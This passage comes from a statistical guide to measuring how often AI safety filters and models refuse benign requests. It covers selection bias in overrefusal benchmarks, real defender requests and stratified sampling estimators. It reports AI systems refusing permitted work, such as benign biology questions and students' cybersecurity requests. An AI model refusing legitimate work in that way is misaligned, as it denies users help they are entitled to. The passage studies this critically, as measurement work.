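The intervals in the last two sections assume that the tester drew requests at random from the target population. Few testers can do that, so many use a benchmark, a published set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Benchmark designers don't draw prompts at random either, because models refuse so few everyday requests that a random sample would contain hardly any refusals. They write prompts that resemble dangerous ones, or keep only prompts that some model has already refused. A system's refusal rate on these prompts can therefore be many times higher than its refusal rate on ordinary requests.

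### Prompts written by hand

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions for *XSTest*, which researchers still use as a quick check on new models. There are ten types of question, with 25 questions in each, and each type resembles a dangerous request in a different way. Some questions use a word with a second, harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some place violence in a video game, and some ask for private details about fictional characters. Every question is a single English sentence, and the team varied the wording within each type to avoid near-copies.

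Small edits to the safe questions, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", then produced 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe questions are needed to detect a model that answers everything, because it would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

Two annotators labelled each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 questions (6.4%), 13 of them about fictional characters. Without that type, its rate would have been 3 in 225, or 1.3%. The overall score therefore depends on how many questions of each type the team chose to write. Weighting can address this problem, as the next section explains. The rates for single types are also imprecise. The 13 refusals in 25 questions give a Wilson interval of 34% to 70%.

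*BioTIER*, a biology benchmark from July 2026, also uses hand-written prompts, but needed specialists to write them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 experts with doctorates write 542 prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. Language models then rated the approved prompts for qualities such as detail and practicality, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill any gaps in coverage. The final set has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for the general public and 144 benign ones that it should always answer. Ten of the 24 benign themes are "close-to-boundary", meaning they touch on risky subjects such as bioweapons but ask only for harmless or widely known information.

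BioTIER counts a response as a refusal if the API returns a stop reason indicating a model refusal or a content filter block. Otherwise, three small models vote on whether the answer contains what the user asked for, so a generic reply about a neighbouring topic also counts as a refusal. The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. The prompts these two refused were mostly in the close-to-boundary themes.

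Repeats of a prompt add little information. If we count each prompt once, Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of 144, with a Wilson interval of about 17% to 31% for its refusal rate.

### Prompts generated by models

Hand-writing is slow, so later designers automated it. OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 benign prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and deception. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, produced them in four steps:

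1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests for each category.
2. The same model rewrote each request into five that sound harmful but should be safe. In one of the examples it worked from, a question about breaking into a house becomes a plea from someone who has lost their keys.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each new prompt was safe.
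4. If the vote went against a prompt, a small Mistral model without safety moderation answered it, and the three moderators judged the answer. If they found the answer harmless, the prompt went into the benchmark after all.

In a check on 100 prompts, the three moderators passed 16% of the harmful ones as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidate prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. But the moderators' real error rate could be higher, because the check took the majority of five votes as the correct label, and the moderators' joint verdict was one of those votes.

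The choice of moderators also affects which models look strict. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator but dropped it because it labelled many prompts harmful that the other moderators labelled safe. It agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts. The Claude 3 models had some of the highest refusal rates on the benchmark. Some of those refusals reflect a disagreement about which prompts are harmful, and on those prompts the benchmark's labels follow the other companies' models.

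OR-Bench also includes a hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, because newer models refused few of the 80,000 prompts. The subset is a random sample of about 1,000 prompts from those that at least three large models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to test whether models still refuse harmful requests.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests for refusal while generating its prompts. A model first extracts people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts in older datasets. A Generator model combines them into a prompt that looks harmful but isn't, and a Discriminator model checks whether it is unsafe. A pool of other models then tries to answer the prompt, which is kept only if at least one of them refuses. Finally, an Orchestrator model checks that the prompt is benign. If a prompt fails at any stage, the Generator tries again using the feedback.

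This process produced about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Roughly 15,000 of them come with model-written answers that developers can use to train their models to refuse less. The other 1,100 form a test set, in which human annotators kept only prompts that look sensitive but can be answered safely given enough context.

The test set is difficult enough that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with less than half of its prompts. The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the prompts under a two-way rule, but 99.7% of its responses counted as useful under a three-way rule that also accepts safe partial answers. Its overrefusal rate could be 12.5% or 0.3%, depending on the rule. A later section covers the errors that automatic judges add to such scores.

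### Requests from real defenders

Real users' requests avoid much of this artificiality. In March 2026 the AI company Scale published an analysis of 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that models refused outright in 12.2% of them. Nobody picked these requests for being hard to answer, so the rate fairly describes how often models refused those students.

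The refusal rate varied widely by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". A team that mostly analyzed logs would have had a refusal rate far below 12.2%.

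Campbell also found that telling the model about one's authorisation seemed to backfire. When Scale rewrote refused requests to remove phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The rewording may not explain the whole drop, because Scale started from requests that a model had already refused, and some of those would get an answer on a second attempt even without changes. The starting rate of 21.8% suggests that Scale reran the original wording too, which would make the comparison fair, but the post does not describe this step.

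The evidence for the students' good intentions also comes from the setting and may not appear in the text of their requests. An attacker could send many of the same requests word for word, so a filter might be correct under its policy to block some of them.

### How selection raises the rate

Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 benign prompts. A model refuses 1% of the 900 that look harmless and half of the 100 that look alarming, so it refuses 59, or 5.9%. The designer keeps only those 59 prompts. If the model makes the same decision each time it sees a given prompt, its refusal rate on the benchmark will be 100%.

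The selected prompts will also overstate the refusal rate of a model that had no part in the selection. If it has the same refusal rates as the first model but its refusals are independent of the first model's, it will refuse half of the 50 alarming prompts and almost none of the 9 harmless-looking ones. That is about 25 of 59, or 43%, compared with 5.9% of the original set.

In general, let $q$ be the chance that a model refuses a given prompt. If one model selects the prompts and a similar model takes the test, the second model's expected score is

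$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = E[q] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{E[q]}$$

where the averages are over the original prompts. The score equals the true rate $E[q]$ only if every prompt is equally likely to draw a refusal. The more the prompts differ, the more selection inflates the score.

OR-Bench shows the effect on real models, because Cui and colleagues tested 20 of them on both the full set and the hard subset:

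| Model | Helped select the hard subset | Refusals, full set | Refusals, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | Yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | Yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Large | No | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No | 5.2% | 9.7% |

The two columns use different refusal judges, but the judges disagreed by only a few percentage points on samples, far too little to explain the gaps. The selection rule guarantees high scores. Cui and colleagues name six models used to select the prompts. If those were the whole group, at least half of them refused each hard prompt, so their average score on the hard subset must be at least 50%. It is 62%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the hard scores are "amplified" and recommend the full set as a better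 guide to normal use.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Llama 2 70B refused slightly fewer prompts from the full set than the two smaller Llama 2 models, but more from the hard subset. It was the only one of the three used to select the hard prompts, and Cui and colleagues suspect that this is the reason. A newer model that wasn't used for selection doesn't have this disadvantage, so some of its apparent progress over the models that were used may be an artefact.

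Third, selection concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 2% of 80,000 prompts labelled benign are actually harmful. If three or more models refuse 80% of the harmful prompts but only 3% of the benign ones, the selected set will contain 1,280 harmful prompts and 2,352 benign ones. The share of mislabelled prompts rises from 2% to 35%, and a model loses points for correctly refusing them.

*UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison from outside the OR-Bench team. It introduces a form of safety training and measures its side effects on two sets of benign prompts that look dangerous. One set is OR-Bench-Hard-1K, and the other is a sample of 1,000 English prompts from the MORBench benchmark, spread evenly across its safety categories. The table shows the share of prompts that each version of one model fully refused.

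| Version of the model | OR-Bench-Hard-1K | MORBench English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.2% | 2.9% |
| After standard safety training | 39.9% | 12.2% |
| After UpSafe training | 30.1% | 5.9% |

The original model's overrefusal rate is nine times as high on one benchmark as on the other. The Wilson intervals are about 24% to 29% and 2% to 4%, so chance can't explain the gap. Different teams built the two sets, so other differences between the prompts probably contribute to the gap, along with how the prompts were selected. Neither rate measures how often the model refuses ordinary requests, because both sets consist of prompts that look dangerous.

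The same pattern appears across more benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' paper. A fixed group of models refused an average of 6.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1% in XSTest and 40.5% in FalseReject. The high rate on FalseReject is an advantage for someone who wants a challenging test, but the spread from 6% to 40% is a reason not to quote any of these figures as the rate at which users get refused.

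### Do hard prompts rank models correctly?

The best argument for hard prompts is that testers need fewer of them to detect differences between systems. On the full OR-Bench, Llama 3 70B refused 2.2% of prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 0.9%. The sample-size formula used earlier for hidden safeguards gives about 1,400 prompts per model to detect this difference. On the hard subset, where the rates are 37.7% and 12.7%, about 44 are enough. If an expert has to check each prompt at $25, the cost falls from about $35,000 to $1,100.

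Testing on hard prompts alone is worthwhile only if they rank models in the right order. For the 20 models with results on both OR-Bench sets, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Of the 190 pairs of models, 27 switch places between the two sets. The agreement is good, but much of it comes from separating very strict models from lenient ones. Among the 12 models that refused less than 8% of the full set, the correlation is only about 0.62. Many current systems are in this range, so a slightly lower refusal rate on a hard benchmark is weak evidence that one of them refuses less in general.

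Gemini 1.0 Pro accounts for eight of the 27 reversals. It refused more than twice as many prompts as Llama 3 70B on the full set, but only about a quarter as many on the hard subset. On the full set, it refused 54% of the prompts in the sexual category and less than 7% in every other category. Few other models showed this pattern, so most of the sexual prompts it refused probably didn't get the three refusals needed to enter the hard subset. Selecting prompts that several models refuse leaves out mistakes that only one system makes. This is a serious drawback for testing a filter, since its mistakes may come from its own rules and training.

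Even the full OR-Bench is made of rewritten harmful requests, so these correlations don't show how well hard prompts predict refusals of ordinary ones. *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, offers a slightly better test. It used six open models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag each item as unsafe, and took about 100 benign and 100 harmful items from each of seven existing benchmarks. The six models' false positive rates had the same order on XSTest as on ToxiChat, which comes from Reddit conversations, but the rates themselves were very different. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, flagged 28% of the benign XSTest prompts but 6% of the benign ToxiChat items.

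The agreement is encouraging but fragile. Three of the models flagged 4%, 6% and 7% of the benign ToxiChat items, so their order could easily be due to chance. On Aegis, another of the seven benchmarks, OLMo-2-7B fell from the lowest false positive rate to the fourth lowest. None of these comparisons uses traffic from a deployed product, which would be the most convincing test.

Hard prompts are more dependable for catching regressions, where a company runs the same prompts before and after an update. In Sun and colleagues' table, standard safety training made the model refuse more on both benchmarks, but full refusals rose by about half on the hard OR-Bench prompts and roughly quadrupled on MORBench. A company can therefore use a hard set to detect a change, but it needs an unselected sample to estimate how much users will notice.

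### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system scores close to perfect. In 2024, Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too easy because Llama 3 70B answered nearly all its safe questions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, three ordinary chat models answered 94% to 97% of them before any extra safety training. XSTest can still detect an update that makes a model refuse more safe questions, but it has little room to show an improvement.

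BioTIER's benign prompts are also close to saturation, except for the strictest Claude models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, scores Beam at 97.2% and the other models in its comparison at 97.7% to 100%. The gap between Beam and the next model is half a percentage point, which is less than one prompt out of 144.

When scores are near the ceiling, a small benign set may not reveal a real change. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July. API-level blocks went from none of its refusals to almost all of them, and the share of dangerous prompts it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Its score on the benign prompts moved by no more than about 2 points. They conclude that more safety need not mean less usefulness, and the result rules out a large increase in false positives on this kind of prompt. But if the new safeguards blocked an extra 1%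 of benign biology questions, we would expect only one or two extra refusals in 144 prompts.

Designers who want to avoid saturation usually look for prompts that current models refuse, which reintroduces the selection problem. They could instead add more prompts without selecting on refusal, but this is expensive when experts have to write them.

A benchmark can also lose its value through contamination, which happens when test prompts, or close variants of them, enter a system's training data. XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject are all public. A company could also add their benign prompts to a filter's training examples, and the filter would then pass the benchmark while still blocking similar questions from users. FalseReject carries an extra risk because the same process produced its training and test prompts. A model trained on its training prompts may learn to recognise the Generator's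 style as well as the difference between safe and unsafe requests.

Fixing a problem that a benchmark exposed is not contamination, as long as the fix also helps with other prompts. After an early version of XSTest and other criticism, Meta dropped Llama 2's default system prompt, which cut full refusals on XSTest's 250 safe questions from 38% to 14%. Because the system prompt was a general instruction, removing it probably reduced refusals on many other safe prompts too.

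SecureBio tries to limit contamination by restricting access to its prompts. According to its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers have to request them. This keeps the full set off the open web, but developers who get the prompts could still train on them.

A tester can check for contamination by writing new prompts by the same method as the published ones. If a filter blocks 2 of 144 published prompts and 14 of 144 new ones, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14. The new prompts may be harder, so the tester can also run both sets on a system that predates the benchmark. If that system blocks about the same share of each, contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

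Old results can also keep circulating long after the models have changed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers 26 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on a sample of 150 benign and 150 harmful prompts. Its scores combine both halves, so a model that refuses everything gets 50%. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both score exactly 50%. The page is a useful record of how models behaved in 2024, but it can't show how strict a filter is in December 2026.

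### Errors in both directions

A benchmark with only benign prompts rewards a filter that never blocks anything, so XSTest, OR-Bench and BioTIER also include prompts that a model should refuse. In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, for an overall accuracy of 54%. OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of 68%, flagging only 10% of the benign items but missing 54% of the harmful ones. The accuracy scores alone don't show that Llama's errors were mostly false alarms and OLMo's were mostly missed harmful items.

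Which error matters more depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each one does. Hu weighs the errors with the formula

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful items, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful items that the moderator lets through, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false positive. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the two errors cost the same. OLMo-2-7B then has a cost of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, which flagged 19% of benign items and missed 9% of harmful ones. Qwen becomes the better choice once a miss costs about 19 times as much as a false positive. For a filter against biological weapons, the ratio is surely far higher than that, so the filter with the lowest overrefusal rate could easily be the wrong one to deploy.

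Hu also tested four dedicated guards, models trained specifically as safety filters. They flagged 4% to 19% of benign items, compared with an average of 33% for the six general-purpose models on the same items. But two of the four missed more harmful items than the general-purpose models, which missed 18% on average. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and ShieldGemma missed 50%.

When a general-purpose model is used as a filter, its exact instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the policy with the original letters lowered the rate to 49%. A company that builds a filter this way should test the exact prompt it plans to deploy, because a published score for the same model may be far off.

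### Filters with a narrow domain

XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject are designed mainly to test refusals by general chatbots, with prompts on subjects such as violence, hate and privacy. Suppose a biology filter blocks 30% of benign virology questions and nothing else. On a general benchmark with 5 virology questions among 1,000 prompts, we would expect it to block one or two, a rate of about 0.15%. That rate may be accurate for the benchmark, but it would badly mislead a virologist, because the filter blocks 30% of benign questions in their field.

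ShieldGemma's policy is similarly mismatched with BeaverTails. The policy covers only four types of harm and the benchmark covers many more, so ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items. Its low false positive rate may have the same cause, since many of the benign items were probably unrelated to those four types of harm.

BioTIER is a much better match for a biology filter, and it counts blocks at the API level. But each of its prompts is a single message without files or tools, while Fable 5's filter also reads attachments and search results. For agents that work with data files, BioSecBench-Refusal is closer to real use. For cybersecurity, Scale's defender requests come from realistic work, but the results don't separate blocks by filters from refusals by models.

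A prompt set in the right domain may still be based on a different policy from the filter's. BioTIER's close-to-boundary prompts are benign by SecureBio's standards, but some may fall under Anthropic's restrictions on dual-use biology. Reporting the ten themes they cover separately from the other 14 shows how much of the block rate comes from the close-to-boundary prompts. If a filter blocks 20 of 60 close-to-boundary prompts and 1 of 84 routine biology prompts, its overall rate is about 15%, but its rate on the routine prompts is about 1%.

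Which prompts count as benign also depends on the user. BioTIER includes 149 dual-use prompts that a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. For those researchers, these prompts would be a harder test of overrefusal than the 144 benign prompts that nearly every model already answers.

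## Stratified sampling of benign requests

To estimate how often a filter blocks ordinary users, a tester needs a sample of their requests or similar ones. But a filter aimed at one field blocks very few everyday requests, so the tester learns little from most of a random sample. In stratified sampling, the tester divides requests into groups called strata, samples each group separately, and weights the results by each group's share of the target population. This can give the same precision as a random sample with a quarter of the queries, although the gain is less certain than the formulas imply.

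### Where benign requests come from

The source from which a tester draws requests is called the sampling frame, and it determines which population the results describe.

Public chat logs contain real conversations that chatbot users agreed to release. They are probably the closest public substitute for everyday traffic, but they overrepresent people who try free or experimental services, and many predate current models. They also contain harmful requests, which the tester has to remove, and repeated rewordings of refused requests.

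Volunteers' histories can match a specific population better, for instance if 40 nurses at one hospital export their last month of requests. But volunteers choose what to hand over and may leave out personal health questions, which a biology filter is especially likely to block. People who already use the filtered product may also have learned to avoid the topics it blocks. And one nurse's requests tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 requests from 40 nurses carry less information than one request from each of 1,000 nurses.

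Exam questions are free, mostly harmless and already sorted by subject, but they represent coursework and benchmark runs. Few people at work phrase a request as a multiple-choice question. Synthetic prompts represent only the instructions used to generate them. They can fill a stratum for which the tester has no real requests, but they can't be used to estimate how common requests in that stratum are.

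The sampling frame can matter more than any other part of the design. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of Claude Fable 5, charts fallback rates that vary between benchmarks and reach 100% on ProgramBench.

A tester can also combine frames, for example by using chat logs to estimate how common biology questions are and exam questions to measure how often the filter blocks them. This works only if the filter blocks users' biology questions and exam questions at the same rate. If biology makes up 1% of traffic and the filter blocks 60% of users' biology questions but every exam question, the estimated overall rate will be biased upward by 0.4 percentage points at any sample size.

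### The stratified estimator

Let $W_h$ be stratum $h$'s share of the target population, $p_h$ its true block rate, and $\hat p_h$ the block rate among the $n_h$ requests that the tester draws from it at random. The estimated overall rate and its variance are

$$\hat p_{\text{st}} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{st}}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

The variances add because the samples from different strata are independent. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of sample sizes, as long as every stratum gets at least one query and the weights are correct.

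When the target population is a fixed list, such as a hospital's standard questions, the variance of each stratum's estimate is multiplied by about $1 - n_h/N_h$. Here $N_h$ is the number of requests on the list in stratum $h$, and $n_h$ is the number tested. Testing 28 of a hospital's 40 biology questions would cut that stratum's variance by about 70%. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, includes this correction.

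The simplest way to divide $n$ queries is proportional allocation, $n_h = nW_h$. It removes one of the two parts of the variance of a simple random sample:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac1n\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h) + \frac1n\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2$$

Stratified sampling removes the variance that comes from differences between strata, because the tester fixes how many requests come from each one. The variance within strata remains, so the benefit depends on how much of the variation lies between strata. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) grouped search queries by interest and popularity. With 2,000 queries, the standard deviation of the relevance score fell from 0.184 to 0.096, a reduction that would otherwise require about 3.7 times as many queries.

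Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, goes further and chooses the sample sizes that minimise the variance. Adding one query to stratum $h$ lowers the variance by about $W_h^2p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. If this saving were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a query there would help, so at the optimum it is equal everywhere. That gives

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

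A stratum therefore gets more queries if it is large or if its block rate is close to 50%.

### An example with 300 queries

Suppose a tester can afford 300 queries and divides benign traffic into three strata:

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Block rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| General science | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points |
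| Biology | 1% | 60% | 0.60 points |

The overall rate is 1.14%, and more than half of it comes from 1% of the traffic. A simple random sample would contain three biology requests on average, and about one sample in 20 would contain none.

| Design | Everyday | General science | Biology | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 270 | about 27 | about 3 | 0.61 points |
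| Proportional allocation | 270 | 27 | 3 | 0.50 points |
| Neyman allocation | 161 | 111 | 28 | 0.31 points |

Proportional allocation helps only modestly because two thirds of the variance lies within the strata. Neyman allocation halves the standard error of the simple random sample. Simple random sampling would need about 1,200 queries to achieve the same reduction.

Biology gets only 28 queries despite contributing the most blocks. A 10-point error in the biology rate moves the overall rate by 0.1 points, while a 1-point error in the everyday rate moves it by 0.9 points.

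### When the everyday stratum has no blocks

If the true refusal rate is 0.1%, there is an 85% chance that all 161 everyday requests pass the filter. The tester then estimates that stratum's rate as zero, with an estimated variance of zero, although the stratum is the largest source of uncertainty in the design.

Suppose the filter blocks none of the 161 everyday requests, 6 of the 111 science requests and 17 of the 28 biology requests. The estimated overall rate is 1.09%, close to the true rate. Its estimated standard error is 0.21 points instead of the correct 0.31, and the Wald interval runs from 0.7% to 1.5%. But the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the everyday stratum extends to 2.3%. Because that stratum has 90% of the weight, it alone could add 2.0 points to the overall rate, which is more than the whole estimate.

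The risk remains even if the block rate for everyday requests is less extreme. If the filter blocked 1% of them, the overall rate would be 1.95%, well above the Wald interval, but there would still be a 20% chance that all 161 sampled requests got through.

More everyday queries would fix this, and they are often cheap. If a query in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, the best allocation for a fixed budget is

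$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

Suppose each query costs 8.4 cents and only science and biology requests need an expert label, at $25 each. The Neyman design above then costs about $3,500. For almost the same money, the tester could send about 2,600 everyday, 105 science and 26 biology requests. The money saved on eight expert labels pays for more than 2,400 extra everyday queries, and the standard error falls to 0.22 points. There is still a 7% chance of seeing no everyday block, but the stratum's upper limit would then add only 0.13 points.

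This calculation assumes short questions. If each query were a $10 agent run, the extra everyday queries would cost over $24,000, so the tester would have to accept a wide interval or make no claim about the overall rate.

### Combining intervals across strata

The table shows 95% intervals for the overall rate, based on the sample above (0 blocks in 161 requests, 6 in 111 and 17 in 28).

| Method | Interval |
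|---|---|
| Wald | 0.7% to 1.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson with an effective sample size | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Combined Wilson intervals | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| Sum of stricter Clopper-Pearson intervals | 0.5% to 4.6% |
| Distribution-free bound | 0% to 10.8% |

*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) starts from the Wald interval, the textbook choice, but points to specialised intervals for small samples.

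The second method, common in surveys, applies an ordinary confidence interval to the effective sample size. Here the estimated variance in the everyday stratum is zero, which makes the overall estimate so low that the 300 queries have an estimated effective sample size of 2,360. The method therefore makes the same mistake as the Wald interval, treating an estimated variance of zero as the true variance, however conservative the interval it uses.

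Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, tested such methods on three strata of equal size. Coverage of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval fell as low as 88% when both the rates and the sampling fractions (the share of each stratum sampled) differed between strata. Upper limits were safer when the stratum with the highest rate also had the highest sampling fraction, as biology does here. But the highest rate in those tests was only six times the lowest, whereas the biology rate here is 600 times the everyday rate.

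Liu and Kott suggest that the upper limit should be no lower than the exact limit for a sample with no blocks, whose size is what the total would be if every stratum had the lowest sampling fraction. In the example, 161 everyday requests correspond to a total of 179, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 1.7%. They describe the rule as often very conservative, and advise against widely varying sampling fractions, which Neyman allocation produces, when the goal is a one-sided limit on a small rate.

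The combined Wilson interval keeps the everyday uncertainty. For each stratum, the tester takes the distance from the estimate to the upper end of its Wilson interval and multiplies it by the stratum's weight. The square root of the sum of the squared distances gives the upper margin:

$$U = \hat p_{\text{st}} + \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,(u_h-\hat p_h)^2}$$

The lower end works the same way. Squaring is appropriate because the strata are independent, so they are unlikely to all be at their limits at once. Yan and Su give another closed-form stratified Wilson interval in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*.

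To guarantee at least 95% coverage, the tester can compute a 98.3% Clopper-Pearson interval in each of the three strata and add up the weighted endpoints. This works because the chance that any of the three intervals misses its true rate is at most 5%. The drawback is a high upper limit of 4.6%, which the overall rate would reach only if the rate in every stratum were at its own upper limit.

The last row adapts a bound from *CleanScore* to block rates. The bound holds at any sample size without assumptions about the distribution of the results, but it doesn't account for how rare blocks are. *CleanScore* always reports such a bound beside the usual large-sample interval, and notes that the bound can be too wide to be useful.

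Bootstrapping within strata has the same weakness as the Wald interval when a stratum has no blocks. *Accelerating Approximate Aggregation Queries with Expensive Predicates* (2021) warns that bootstrap intervals may be too narrow if any stratum has fewer than about 30 samples, and suggests widening them with an upper bound on that stratum's rate. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labelled samples per stratum for intervals based on the normal curve. These minimums aren't enough when blocks are rare, because the intervals' reliability depends on the expected number of blocks. The everyday stratum meets both minimums with 161 requests, but its expected number of blocks is only 0.16.

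Bayesian intervals avoid the zero variance, but the prior has a large effect. With a separate uniform prior in each stratum, the estimated overall rate rises from 1.09% to 1.71%, mostly because the prior adds half a percentage point for everyday requests. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.40%. A hierarchical model is also risky, because three strata with such different rates provide little basis for estimating the rate for everyday requests.

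As with a single sample, the Wilson version is the better default for describing a rate, and the Clopper-Pearson version is safer for claiming that the rate is below a threshold.

### When the weights are guesses

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the weights. Suppose biology makes up 3% of traffic instead of 1%, and everyday requests make up 88%. The true overall rate would then be 2.34%, about twice the tester's estimate. More queries would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

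Tab counts from a log can replace a guess if the log represents the target population. Suppose a tester takes 2,000 random requests from it, has a cheap model sort them by topic, and finds 20 about biology. The share is 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.65% to 1.54%, so biology's contribution to the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 points. Estimating the weights from $N'$ sorted requests adds about

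$$\frac{1}{N'}\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2$$

to the variance. With 2,000 requests, the standard error of the Neyman design rises from 0.31 to 0.33 points. With only 300, it rises to 0.47, and most of the gain from stratifying is gone. Sorting a few thousand requests is therefore well worth the cost, because it doesn't require sending them to the filter.

The formula assumes the sorting is correct. If the cheap model puts a third of biology requests into the everyday stratum, the tester must sort the test prompts with the same model, so that the weights and rates describe the same groups.

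If no suitable log exists, reporting a table of results under several sets of weights is more honest than reporting one overall rate. With the block rates from the example, a hospital whose staff send 50% everyday, 10% science and 40% biology requests would have an overall rate of 24.6%.

### Importance sampling

A tester with a large pool of benign requests may have a score for each one, such as the verdict of an open safety classifier. Importance sampling uses the scores directly. The tester draws risky-looking requests more often, then gives each result a lower weight to compensate. If a uniform draw would pick request $i$ with probability $1/N$ and the tester picks it with probability $q_i$, the estimate is

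$$\hat p_{\text{IS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\frac{1/N}{q_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the filter blocks the request and 0 if not. The estimate is unbiased as long as every request that the filter might block has some chance of being drawn.

Suppose the pool has 10,000 requests, of which the filter would block 114. An open classifier marks 500 requests as risky, including 100 of the 114. If the tester takes half of the 300 draws from the marked requests, each marked result gets a weight of 0.1 and each unmarked result a weight of 1.9. The standard error falls from 0.61 to 0.34 percentage points.

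However, one blocked request raises the estimate by 0.63 points if it is unmarked, compared with 0.03 if it is marked. Relying more on the classifier, by drawing a larger share of the sample from marked requests, widens this gap. If 95% of the draws come from marked requests, each unmarked result has a weight of 19, and the standard error is 0.95 points, which is higher than with simple random sampling.

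Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two approaches by giving each stratum its proportional share of the sample and using importance sampling within it. They tested this method on classifiers whose errors they knew and compared its mean squared error with that of simple random sampling. A value of 9 in the table means that 100 labels were about as informative as 900 random ones.

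| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for estimating overrefusal. But on a second, smaller set of digits with 80 labels, plain importance sampling did better than the combination (3.44 versus 2.20). Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also prove that the combination can do worse than either method alone if the scores are misleading enough.

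An outside tester would probably see smaller gains. The experiments used scores from the classifier under test, such as its uncertainty about each answer, but a filter's scores are hidden from outside testers. The experiments also included several settings for how strongly to favour high scores, and someone with a single budget of 300 queries can't try more than one.

### Allocation with a substitute classifier

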